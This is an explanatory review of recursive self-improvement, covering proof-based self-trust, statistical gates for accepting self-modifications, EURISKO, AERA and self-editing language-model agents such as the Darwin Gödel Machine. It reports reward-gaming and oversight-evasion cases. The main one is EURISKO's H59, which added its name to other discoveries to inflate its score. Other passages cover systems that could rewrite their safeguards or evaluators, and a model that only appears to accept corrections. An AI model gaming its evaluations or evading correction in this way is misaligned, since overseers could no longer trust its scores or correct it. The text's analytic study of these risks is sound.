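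One partial solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₁₀₀ can trust a successor that uses *T*₉₉, which can trust one that uses *T*₉₈. After 100 rewrites, the agent has only *T*₀ and can't approve another successor in this way. A seed AI's theory would become weaker with each version while the AI became more capable. A refinement replaces the fixed level with an unspecified number *κ*, so that the agent and its successor can use the same written theory. But the agent still trusts its successor's results only with *κ* − 1 in place of *κ*, so trust still weakens with each rewrite.

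Another approach replaces certainty with probability. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can consistently hold beliefs about its own probabilities that are accurate to within a small margin. For example, it might be certain that it gives some statement a probability between 0.69 and 0.71, but not that the probability is exactly 0.70. This removes one barrier to self-trust, but it doesn't by itself produce an agent that can approve its successors.

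Too much trust in successors is also dangerous. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and any day will do. It reasons that its successor tomorrow will act only in ways that provably get the button pressed, so it doesn't need to press the button today. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way about the day after, and no version ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. A good solution to the Löbian obstacle has to let an agent trust its successors without allowing this kind of circular reasoning.

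### Trusting a successor that nobody can predict

An agent usually can't avoid these logical problems by working out exactly what its successor will do. As Fallenstein and Soares (2015) explained in *Vingean Reflection*, an agent that could predict every action of a more intelligent successor would already be as intelligent as the successor. They named the problem after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write realistic characters much cleverer than himself. The agent has to reason about its successor in more general terms, such as "it will take only actions that it has good reason to think will achieve the goal".

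In Everitt and colleagues' theorem, the realistic agent compares successors by the expected results of everything they would do. This is a weakness, because the agent can calculate those results only if it can already foresee its successors' decisions. Fallenstein and Soares argued that the usual theory of expected utility has the same fault. They studied agents that use proofs because a proof can cover actions that the agent hasn't foreseen. They didn't expect real AIs to base all their decisions on proofs, but they considered proof-based agents the best formal model then available.

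It is hard to know how much the Löbian obstacle would matter to a real seed AI. People delegate work all the time without proving that their own reasoning is sound. The makers could also assume that *T* is reliable, conclude that a long chain of successors using *T* is safe, and build in permission for any successor of that type. The AI then wouldn't need to prove that *T* is reliable. But the permission would cover only designs the makers had thought of, and the AI's best ideas might not be among them.

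### Evidence in place of proof

Recent systems mostly avoid the obstacle by giving up proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, judges changes to its code by test results. But a lucky score can look like an improvement, and a system that tries many changes will get many lucky scores.

Wu and colleagues designed a stricter gate. It sets a limit *δ* on the probability of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement, and divides this limit among all the attempts, allowing at most *δ*/[*k*(*k* + 1)] at attempt *k*. If *δ* is 5%, this allows 2.5% at the first attempt, 0.83% at the second and 0.045% at the tenth. The total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts there are, whereas the risk would keep growing if every attempt were allowed the same probability of error.

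One version of the test works like a series of bets. The system starts with one unit of money. On each fresh test case, it bets a quarter of its money that the new version will do better than the old one. A win multiplies its money by 1.25, a loss by 0.75, and a tie changes nothing. If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of ever reaching 40 units is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The first attempt therefore succeeds if the money reaches 40 units, which takes at least 17 wins. The tenth attempt has to reach 2,200 units, which takes at least 35 wins.

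Small improvements are very expensive to confirm. For a simpler test with a fixed number of cases *n*, Wu and colleagues showed that it is enough to have

*n* > (2/*μ*²)(√ln(1/*α*) + √ln(1/*β*))²

where *μ* is the size of the improvement, *α* is the permitted error and *β* is the chance of missing a real improvement. Suppose *α* is 2.5% and *β* is 20%. An improvement of ten percentage points then needs about 2,000 cases, and an improvement of one point needs about 203,000. By the tenth attempt, the one-point improvement needs about 327,000. Cleverer tests can manage with fewer.

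Wu and colleagues tried their gate on a program that chooses settings for a numerical calculation. They ran it 2,000 times, with 40 proposed changes in each run. A quick screening test on its own let through at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the runs. The full gate let none through, and the program finished with a slightly higher success rate (77.7% instead of 75.8%), but it needed about nine times as many test comparisons. Testing each change separately at the 5% level also let none through and required a little less testing, so this experiment doesn't show that the lifetime limit was necessary.

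They also ran a short demonstration with an image classifier. The first change raised its accuracy by 11.9 points on the confirmation images, and the gate accepted it. The second change scored 0.4 points better during development but very slightly worse on the confirmation images, so the gate rejected it. The demonstration shows that the procedure works with a real neural network, but two attempts are far too few to estimate the error rate over a long series.

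### Allowing a few mistakes

A gate that almost never makes a mistake may also accept almost nothing. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, therefore limit the proportion of accepted changes that are harmful instead of trying to prevent every harmful change. Their method, TRUST, becomes more permissive as the system accepts more changes, because one mistake among five accepted changes is a smaller proportion than one out of one. With their settings and no other adjustments, it would allow a 1% error at the first of 30 rounds, and 5% once it had accepted four changes.

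Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on agents that could edit their own scaffolds while the weights of their language models stayed fixed. They used two models and three sets of tasks, which covered answering questions by combining several documents, reading with arithmetic, and programming. The table averages their results over the six combinations of model and task set. The greedy gate accepts any change that raises the test score, and PACE is a rival method that limits the error at each round separately. SGM-H is a version of Wu and colleagues' gate.

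| Gate | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Real improvements accepted | Final gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 points |
| SGM-H | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 points |

TRUST rejected about six in seven of the real improvements but still finished with the highest average gain. The greedy gate accepted far more improvements but lost much of the benefit to bad changes. SGM-H accepted only three changes across all the runs, partly because the validation sets held just 200 examples. By the formula above, a set that size can confirm an improvement at the first attempt only if the improvement is at least about 32 points. A larger set might have changed the comparison.

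TRUST's guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. With the settings used in the experiments, a change counts as harmful only if it lowers the true score by at least ten points, and the guarantee allows up to 30% of accepted changes to be harmful. Ten changes in a row that each lowered the score by nine points would count as no errors. Researchers who study updates to medical software call this gradual decline "bio-creep". It didn't happen in the experiments, where the average worst fall was less than a tenth of a point. The guarantee also depends on an assumption about how much a system benefits from seeing the same test examples again, and Gao and colleagues don't yet know how to measure that benefit from data.

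Both guarantees concern a score that people have chosen. If a change raises the score but damages the system's goal, the gate will still count it as an improvement. Wu and colleagues say their method can't repair a badly chosen objective or limit rare catastrophes. The method also bars the system from altering the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much error it has used up. This gives up Schmidhuber's ambition of a machine that can rewrite everything, but is probably sensible for a first version. Even when everything works, the restriction limits how much the system can improve. Wu and colleagues proved that if each attempt can supply only a limited amount of evidence, the expected number of accepted changes is finite. Under a fixed lifetime limit on error, the system would eventually stop improving.

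### Improving until it can no longer learn

A proof that a change is an improvement can mislead if it concerns the wrong quantity. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) showed that an agent can lose its ability to learn even if it changes itself only when it can prove that the change immediately increases its utility.

Their example is a program that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two groups by checking whether a polynomial is positive or negative. The program may raise the highest power in its polynomial whenever this increases its utility. Suppose its utility is its score on ten examples that somebody labelled by tossing a coin. A polynomial with powers up to *x*⁹ can match any labels on ten different points, so the program can keep adding powers until its score is perfect. Each increase in the score is real and easy to prove. But the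 program has learned nothing, so it will be right about new examples only half the time.

The VC dimension of a family of rules, a standard measure of its capacity, is the largest number of points the rules can label in every possible way. For these polynomials, it is one more than the highest power. Wang and colleagues proved that a self-modifying agent keeps a general guarantee of being able to learn if and only if the capacity of all the rules it could ever reach has a fixed limit. They recommend accepting a change only if it improves performance on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the system's capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of data. Replacing one training method with another is usually harmless by this standard, because it doesn't change which rules the system can represent.

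The guarantee has to hold for every possible source of data, so a system that exceeds the limit may still learn well from real data. Large neural networks, for example, can often memorise random labels and yet learn well from real data. But beyond the limit this theory no longer guarantees success, and the makers would have to rely on experience with similar systems. That experience may be a poor guide if the seed keeps inventing new kinds of system.

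*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same result to human control. When people correct an AI, they give it a limited number of examples to learn from. A system whose capacity has grown too far might fit 100 corrections exactly and behave as badly as before in the next case. A realistic agent with the wrong goal would try to refuse the corrections, but this system could accept every one without learning what they were meant to teach, and its makers might take its obedience as a sign that the corrections had worked.

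## What happened when seeds were built from small readable rules?

A proof searcher or a statistical gate can approve a change that no person has read. A few researchers instead built self-modifying programs from rules short enough for people to read, which the programs could change one at a time. The best-documented attempts are EURISKO, from the early 1980s, and AERA, from 2013.

### AM and its short definitions

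Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began with a program called AM, which appeared in 1976 and explored elementary mathematics. AM stored each concept as a short test in the programming language Lisp. For example, its test for a set of sets checked that something was a set and that everything inside it was also a set. To find a more general concept, AM could replace "set" with "list" in the test and look for examples. Rules of thumb, or heuristics, suggested which changes to try.

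AM used one heuristic to define a new concept from the overlap between two others, when some but not all examples of one were also examples of the other. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes how this led to prime numbers. AM found that some factorisations of numbers were pairs, made a concept of those, and examined which numbers had them. It later restricted addition to prime numbers and proposed that every even number is a sum of primes, which is close to a famous unproved conjecture.

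AM then stopped producing useful ideas. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) explains that AM had been changing short pieces of Lisp, which worked because Lisp happens to express mathematical ideas very compactly. A small change to a two-line definition often gave another sensible idea. But as AM built new concepts from earlier ones, the definitions grew to half a page, and small changes to them seldom gave anything useful. Lenat thought AM needed new heuristics for the subjects it had uncovered, so he built EURISKO to find them by treating heuristics as one more subject to explore.

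### Rules that edit rules

In the first attempts, each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, and many of these were more than a page long. When Lenat let the heuristics modify each other, the resulting rules were almost always useless and often harmful.

Over six years, he divided the long parts into dozens of small labelled slots. One slot might hold a quick test of whether a rule could be relevant, another a slower test of whether it really was, and another whatever the rule printed when it finished. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, which made changes less likely to break it. As an invented example, if changing one line has a 2% chance of breaking each other line in the piece, a change to a 60-line piece breaks nothing about 30% of the time (0.98⁵⁹), and a change to a 3-line piece breaks nothing 96% of the time. The labels also helped, because EURISKO had a record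 of what kind of code belonged in each slot and roughly how long it should take to run.

EURISKO stored each heuristic in a *unit*, which the journalist George Johnson likens to a box containing slots. It used the same kind of unit for sets, numbers and spaceships, so a heuristic that could modify those units could also modify other heuristics.

Lenat describes one such change in detail. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, so another heuristic triggered an attempt to make it more general. EURISKO changed an AND to an OR in H12's quick test for relevance. The new version passed the quick test much more often, but it passed the slower test no more often than before. EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in an IF slot, and another prohibited generalising the quick test in any way.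 Most of these were likely to be too extreme, so EURISKO followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the first and a variant of the second.

This is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale, because the program changed how it would make later changes. Lenat hoped EURISKO could also improve how it chose topics, tasks and rules, so he stored its main control loop as units. This made EURISKO better at explaining what it was doing and helped it detect slow rules and possible infinite loops. But its attempts to modify its own control code "always resulted in bugs".

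### The Traveller contests

EURISKO's best-known success came in a tournament based on Traveller, a science-fiction game. Each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet, following more than 100 pages of rules. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, which allowed about 10⁵⁰ designs, so nobody could search them all.

Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the weapons, the damage and the rest of the game. He also gave EURISKO a starting fleet of twenty large ships, close to what most other players would bring. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated battles, and compared the winners with the losers. It then wrote general rules that would have favoured the winning design, and checked them against earlier battles. At first its changes were random, but the new rules increasingly guided them.

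The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, the enemy lost about 5 of its twenty or so large ships in the first exchange of fire and sank about 15 of EURISKO's. After four exchanges, the enemy had one ship left and EURISKO had 46. The fleet won the 1981 tournament, although neither Lenat nor anyone else on the project had played the game before.

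The organisers changed the game's rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a mostly fast, unarmoured fleet. Many of its earlier designs had become illegal or useless, but most of the general rules it had drawn from them still worked. One was that the best value for a design parameter is usually close to an extreme but not quite at it. The second win is therefore better evidence of learning than the first.

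Lenat acknowledged that EURISKO had found loopholes rather than principles of naval warfare. Under the 1981 rules, for instance, a crew hit cut a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

Lenat also steered the program a good deal. EURISKO ran for 1,300 hours, and he reviewed its work every 12 hours or so, roughly a hundred times in all. He removed rules that seemed wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and added that neither could have won alone.

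EURISKO relied on both simulated battles and Lenat to evaluate its work. Lenat could do this only because he could read the rules. The contests are therefore good evidence that readability helps people guide a self-modifying program, but weak evidence of what EURISKO could have done unattended.

People also had a large part in EURISKO's other main success, the invention of three-dimensional electronic devices. In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons describe how the program started by combining materials and electric fields, and quickly reinvented some standard components. Gibbons, the team's expert, decided that this level was too low and had it work with conduction paths instead. EURISKO then found a simple device that carries out two logical operations at once. About one in 500 of the plausible devices it examined was interesting.

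### A heuristic that took the credit

EURISKO gave each unit a worth between 0 and 1,000, based on how useful the unit had been. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat examined it but couldn't see at first what made it so good. After monitoring it, he found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This was hard to prevent, because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code and could have altered any safeguard he added. He finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it.

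H59 is an early example of a self-modifying system corrupting the records it uses to judge itself. It also shows that people can read a short rule without seeing what it does. The text of H59 was available from the start, but its high score made sense only to someone who knew how EURISKO assigned credit. Lenat examined the rule because its score of 999 was so striking. He might have missed a rule that occasionally received a little undeserved credit.

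Another heuristic was that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and EURISKO should delete them. Luckily, this heuristic was one of the first EURISKO deleted.

### Where the programs stalled

EURISKO generally did worse when it changed code that Lenat hadn't divided into small pieces:

| What EURISKO changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fleet designs and the rules for making them | It won two tournaments, with Lenat choosing among the rules |
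| Heuristics in small labelled slots | A high proportion of the new rules were useful |
| Heuristics in long blocks | It almost always made them worse |
| Ordinary program code, including some of its own | Most changes were useless or caused bugs, but a few saved time |
| Its control loop | Every attempt caused bugs |

Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute much of the programs' success to how they represented concepts. A program that blindly changes the form of its rules needs a notation in which such changes usually alter the content sensibly. Lisp happened to be such a notation for mathematics, but Lenat had to design one for heuristics. Lenat and Brown asked where the meaning of AM's discoveries lay, since some of it seemed to come from the notation.

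A growing system would have to keep improving its notation, since new subjects need new kinds of slot. EURISKO could do this to some extent. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered roughly a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot. But none of the heuristics was a powerful new rule specific to mathematics.

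Haase, who had partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO at MIT, found a further reason for AM's failure. A discovery program can keep going only if it uses its new concepts to make more. AM broke this cycle at its most famous step, when it arrived at numbers. It compared lists of the same size and replaced every item with the same symbol, so that the lists differed only in length. Lenat named the resulting lists "Numbers", and AM went on to define addition and multiplication. But the heuristic that made this step could detect only a few fixed kinds of similarity between lists. It could do nothing more with the lists it had produced, whose items were all the same, and AM never used the heuristic again.

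If this is right, a seed AI can make a brilliant discovery that doesn't help it make the next one. In the chain-reaction formula, *k* then depends on both how good a result is and whether the system can work with it. Haase was building a program called Cyrano to avoid this fault, but in 1987 he could only predict that it would take the further steps AM had missed.

Somebody also had to enter the concepts and starting heuristics for each new subject, as Lenat had done for Traveller. According to LessWrong's entry on EURISKO, this led him to start Cyc, the common-sense project that Hanson cited.

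Other researchers could not easily settle these questions. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" despite its interesting behaviour, because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. Lenat also kept EURISKO's code largely to himself. After his death in 2023, a programmer using the name White_Flame reported finding both programs in an archive of old Stanford files (*Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*). Another programmer, seveno4, has published instructions for running EURISKO on a modern computer (*EURISKO*). Researchers could now test what happens when EURISKO runs without anyone removing its bad rules.

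### AERA's small models

Three decades after the Traveller contests, a European group tried to grow a system from a seed with much less steering. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, or AERA. "Autocatalytic" means that its components help produce one another, "endogenous" that its behaviour comes from its own goals and operation, and "reflective" that it can inspect itself.

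AERA's seed is a small amount of hand-written code that contains top-level goals, called drives, and a few initial *models*. A model links two patterns by cause and effect. For example, one might say that if a hand is holding a cube and moves to a certain place, the cube will end up there too. AERA can use the model in both directions:

- If it observes a hand holding a cube and moving, it predicts where the cube will be.
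- If it has the goal of getting the cube to that place, it sets itself the subgoal of holding the cube and moving the hand there.

A model can also contain equations, such as one that calculates an object's next position from its speed. In the 2013 version, these had to be linear.

Each time AERA uses a model, it records the input, the output and which model it used. It then compares the prediction with what happens. Models that predict well run more often, and AERA eventually deletes those that predict badly. AERA also treats its records of model use as observations, like the signals from its cameras and microphones, so it can build models of its own operation.

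Nivel and colleagues kept the models small for much the same reason that Lenat shortened his slots. Adding or replacing a small model disturbs less of the system, and a simple model is more likely to serve several purposes. AERA has no separate planner or learning module. A skill consists of many models that work together, so the system can revise the skill by changing one of them.

The word "bounded" in the title refers to limits on what AERA can rewrite. It can't rewrite the *executive*, the program that runs the models. Its designers also kept it from rewriting how its motivations are managed, because changes there could let it escape the limits they had set. They planned these protections from the start, whereas Lenat added his protected code only after H59 appeared.

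### Learning to give an interview

Nivel and colleagues tested AERA with a system called S1, which watched two people talk and then took the place of either one. In the first experiment, an interviewer told an interviewee to move objects around a table, with instructions such as "take a blue cube" and then "put it there". S1's seed contained the top-level goals for both roles and some knowledge of basic actions, such as moving a hand.

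S1 watched for about two and a half minutes, or roughly 17 turns of conversation. It then took both roles without any errors that the researchers could find on video. It had learned to connect "there" with a pointing gesture and to get an object moved by asking the other person to move it. S1 also interpreted "it" as whichever object mattered most to its current goals.

The second experiment was much harder. The participants discussed recycling, using a vocabulary of 100 words and a wide variety of sentences. Nobody gave S1 a grammar or a list of permitted sentences. Its seed was the same as before, plus models that rewarded the interviewer for getting the interviewee to speak and the interviewee for speaking. After about 20 hours of observation, S1 could conduct an interview in either role, and Nivel and colleagues reported no mistakes. It put words in the right order, asked questions in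 a suitable sequence, gave appropriate answers and pointed at the right objects. It also learned to interrupt when the interview was running out of time.

This is an impressive result for such a small seed, and 20 hours of conversation is far less data than a language model needs. But the test was narrow. S1 watched two of its own developers, and one of them talked to it afterwards. The speech recogniser could output only the 100 permitted words. S1 could also learn which answer went with which question without knowing anything about plastic.

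A short test can also easily miss mistakes. If the test in the first experiment had 17 turns, a system that made mistakes on 16% of turns would still have about a 5% chance of completing it perfectly. The second experiment is more convincing because its sessions lasted tens of minutes, but they covered the same kind of interview that S1 had been watching.

The experiments show that S1 acquired skills, but less clearly that it became better at acquiring them. Error counts alone can't establish whether its self-improvement was recursive. Researchers could test this by comparing how quickly S1 learns the recycling interview with and without the models from the first experiment.

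### Experience in place of proof

A Gödel machine needs a proof before each rewrite, but AERA tries out its models and keeps those that work. Nivel and colleagues assume that any real system will have too little knowledge, time and computing power to act optimally, so its makers can expect only its best effort. Even AERA's facts are provisional, each with a likelihood between 0 and 1 and a period during which it is supposed to hold.

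Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber made the contrast explicit in their 2016 paper *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*. They observed that researchers usually start with an agent and a proposed change, and ask whether the agent can prove that the change is good. Schmidhuber's own Gödel machine takes this approach. They noted that it leaves out where the proposal came from and how to build an agent that can judge it. They suggested growing a system through experience instead, with people guiding its education and testing how well it understands what it has learned.

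This avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the need to write axioms for a conversation about recycling. But the system will sometimes adopt a harmful change, so its safety depends on somebody noticing in time. Small changes make the harm easier to notice only if their effects are also small. H59 was just one of EURISKO's many heuristics, but it distorted the scores that the system relied on.

AERA's tests also mainly measure whether a model predicts correctly, which doesn't show that it is good for people. An accurate model of how to deceive an interviewer would pass. The fixed drives are supposed to prevent AERA from using its models to deceive, so its makers still have to get the drives right at the start.

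In *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning* (2020), Thórisson developed the approach into a broader theory. He proposed that a learner should organise its knowledge around causes, begin from correlations and analogies, and use many small models that it can revise individually. He expected that such a learner could study any phenomenon that overlaps with what it already knows, provided its seed refers to something it can observe. The theory draws on working systems, including AERA, but its generality is a hypothesis that would need testing on very different tasks.

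Outside researchers have taken up parts of the idea. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review of systems that build their own picture of the world, includes AERA and stresses Thórisson's requirement that the architecture grow from seeds. *ActPC-Chem* (2024) proposes a system whose rules can rewrite other rules, and compares it to AERA because both predict events, measure their errors and revise their rules. But ActPC-Chem doesn't adopt AERA's methods for representing rules and directing attention, because they don't always fit its mathematics.

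### Are a million readable rules readable?

One of AERA's models is far easier to read than a neural network weight. It has two patterns and perhaps an equation, and people can check whether it is true. But a system that handled the real world might need a million of these models. At a minute each, someone working 2,000 hours a year would take more than eight years to read them all, and by then the system would have replaced many of them.

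Reading all the models still wouldn't reveal how they work together. A million models form about 500 billion pairs, and a skill may depend on dozens of models at once. AERA also chooses which models to run based on its current goals and available computing time, so it could handle the same situation differently when those change, even if its models hadn't. Nivel and colleagues accept this and say that the system constantly recomputes how to do things.

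Because AERA records each use of a model, people could try to explain an action by working backwards through the subgoals and predictions that led to it. If twenty models were involved, they would have twenty short records to read, which is far quicker than tracing a language model's answer. AERA's makers could therefore often explain why it had acted as it did, even if they couldn't predict what it would do in new cases, but for a seed AI they would need to be able to do both.

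Even a simple rule is also unreadable if people don't understand its terms. Lenat could follow AM's work on numbers because he recognised that its featureless lists represented numbers, and named them. If a system invented thousands of its own concepts, no one would name them all, and some might not match any idea that people have.

Small models also make it easy to lose something important without noticing. AERA regularly deletes the models it has used least recently. This saves memory, but a model of a rare emergency might go unused for years and be deleted before it is needed. The makers could protect such models if they knew in advance which ones they were.

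### Why trained networks went further

Neither EURISKO nor AERA led to anything as capable as today's language models. One reason is that people had to supply so much. Lenat had to write 146 units before EURISKO could play one game, and S1 relied on a separate speech recogniser with a preset vocabulary. Neural networks can learn to recognise speech and images from examples, and language models learn from text that people wrote for other purposes.

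Networks also learn far more from each hour of computing. Each of EURISKO's simulated battles took between 2 and 30 minutes, so even if it had done nothing else for 1,300 hours, it would have fought between 2,600 and 39,000 of them. The training program for the smallest GPT-2 learns from almost half a million predictions at every step. It can calculate how to adjust every weight at once because a small change in a weight makes a small change in the error. No such calculation can show whether changing AND to OR would improve a rule, so a program like EURISKO has to try the change and wait for the results.

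The comparison isn't entirely fair, because systems of readable rules have had far less money and computing power. With more of both, EURISKO could have run many more battles. But more computing power alone wouldn't have solved the problem Lenat and Brown described, because EURISKO would still have needed a suitable notation for each new subject, and it was never very good at inventing one.

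## What happens when language-model agents rewrite their own code?

EURISKO usually caused bugs when it edited ordinary program code, because it changed the text without regard to what the program did. Language models can write working programs, and since 2023 several groups have used them to build agents that edit themselves. Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the code around the model. In most of these agents, the model rewrites the scaffold while its own weights stay fixed. People can therefore read the scaffold after each change, but they can't read the model that makes the changes.

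### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-documented of these systems drops the original Gödel machine's demand for a proof and tests each change on programming tasks instead. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a deliberately simple agent. It consisted of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system puts this agent in an archive and then repeats these steps:

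1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the request by editing its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. On the harder benchmark, the most promising agents get another 140.
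5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where *α* is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. An untried agent that solves 20% gets 0.047, so the system is about ten times less likely to choose it. But once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two agents have nearly equal chances. The system therefore never quite gives up on an agent that scored badly.

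Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, with one new agent per round. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems reported in Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 20.0% for the first agent to 50.0% for the best one. On Polyglot, where the agents used o3-mini to solve the tasks, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that the system chose the best agent by its score on those 50 tasks, which partly reflected luck. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

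Most of the improvements would look familiar to a programmer. The agents became able to view selected lines of a file and to replace one exact piece of text without overwriting the rest. They also began to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. However, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, which they needed to do to make any further changes. The archive kept these failures from ending the run.

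### How much did self-modification contribute?

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

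The third row matters most for the design of a seed AI. In that version, a fixed agent wrote every change to the other agents, so no improvement could help produce the next one. It still achieved 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench Verified, and it cost about $10,000. Most of the gain therefore came from having an AI write and test changes. Letting improved agents write the later changes added the other 11 points and more than doubled the cost.

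The extra points are some evidence of recursive self-improvement, because the improved agents seem to have been better at making further improvements. But the numbers are small. On Polyglot, the difference between 38% and 28% is five tasks. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the full system's result at least seems repeatable.

Removing the archive did far more damage. The eventual winner on SWE-bench Verified had two ancestors that scored below their own parents. A system that kept only its best agent might have discarded them, but an archive lets a system keep a weaker version until a later change makes it useful. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that evolution struggles to find useful combinations of changes that would each be harmful alone.

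The absolute scores deserve little weight. Epoch AI has rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" since September 2026. An OpenAI audit earlier that year found that models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. A gain within one experiment is more informative, since the same model attempted tasks from the same source at the beginning and the end. Even so, the agents might have adapted to the quirks of the tests, especially because o1 could see the official tests when it proposed improvements. Zhang and colleagues looked for memorised answers in the agents' code and found none. They also tried the best SWE-bench agent on Polyglot, which it had never seen, and it solved 28.9% of the tasks, about twice as many as the starting agent.

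The choice of model can matter more than the rewriting. When Zhang and colleagues replaced o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting scaffold solved 32.0% of the tasks on the full Polyglot benchmark, slightly more than the best evolved scaffold solved with o3-mini after 80 rounds. The evolved scaffold solved 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it lost nearly all of its advantage over the starting scaffold. Some of the rewriting had apparently made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't have.

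### What other systems change and leave fixed

An earlier example, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) from 2023, starts with an improver, a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of other programs. STOP then gives the improver its own code to improve. It scores each new improver by its *meta-utility*, an estimate of the quality of the programs the improver produces. Zhang and colleagues object that the tasks in such systems don't always require the skills that self-improvement needs. They tested their own agents on programming because editing an agent's code is itself a programming task.

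The Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025) is closer to the Darwin Gödel Machine, since a single agent both solves programming problems and edits its own code. Zhang and colleagues imitated this approach in the version that always chose the best agent yet found as the parent. The 39.7% in the table is that version's score, so it doesn't show how well the Self-Improving Coding Agent itself performed.

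An agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes how the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) therefore judges an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 45% of its tasks but its children average 30%, while another solves 35% and its children average 50%. Comparing only the agents' own scores would favour the first, but comparing their clades would favour the second. Judging clades is a more direct attempt to measure recursive self-improvement, although it needs enough descendants for a reliable estimate.

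The survey also describes Gödel Agent, which changes its code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds and revises its tools while working on a problem. The table compares the main designs. Its last row is a contrasting case in which the weights change but the scaffold doesn't.

| System | What can change | What stays fixed | What judges a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The program that improves other programs | The model's weights | How good the resulting programs are |
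| Self-Improving Coding Agent | The agent's code | The model's weights | Programming tasks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, instructions and workflow | The model's weights, the archive, the rule for choosing parents and the benchmark | Programming tasks, plus a check that the agent can still edit code |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The model's weights | Estimates based on whole clades |
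| Gödel Agent | The running program, including how it modifies itself | The model's weights | Feedback from its tasks |
| Self-training for storage space | The model's weights | The instructions and the working loop | Storage space gained |

Some recent systems can change more of their own machinery. Hyperagents (2026) can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this design with gains in several fields. The design is attractive because, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a fixed procedure written by people limits how far an agent can improve. The Red Queen Gödel Machine also changes the evaluators along with the agents. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that it does so within limited periods, to keep the scores stable enough to guide the search. A changing evaluator can keep the tasks from becoming too easy, but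 it also gives the system a way to lower its own standards.

There has been less independent checking than the number of systems might suggest. In *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, Li, Li and Li (2026) promise "reproducible engineering evidence" for what they call MetaAI, in which people design the first AI and AIs design its successors. They compared published descriptions of several systems and concluded that the Darwin Gödel Machine was the clearest example, but they didn't rerun it to confirm its scores. They also released a small experiment that keeps a change only if the agent solves more of ten programming problems, but published no results from it. With only ten problems, a single lucky answer would be enough for the system to accept a useless change.

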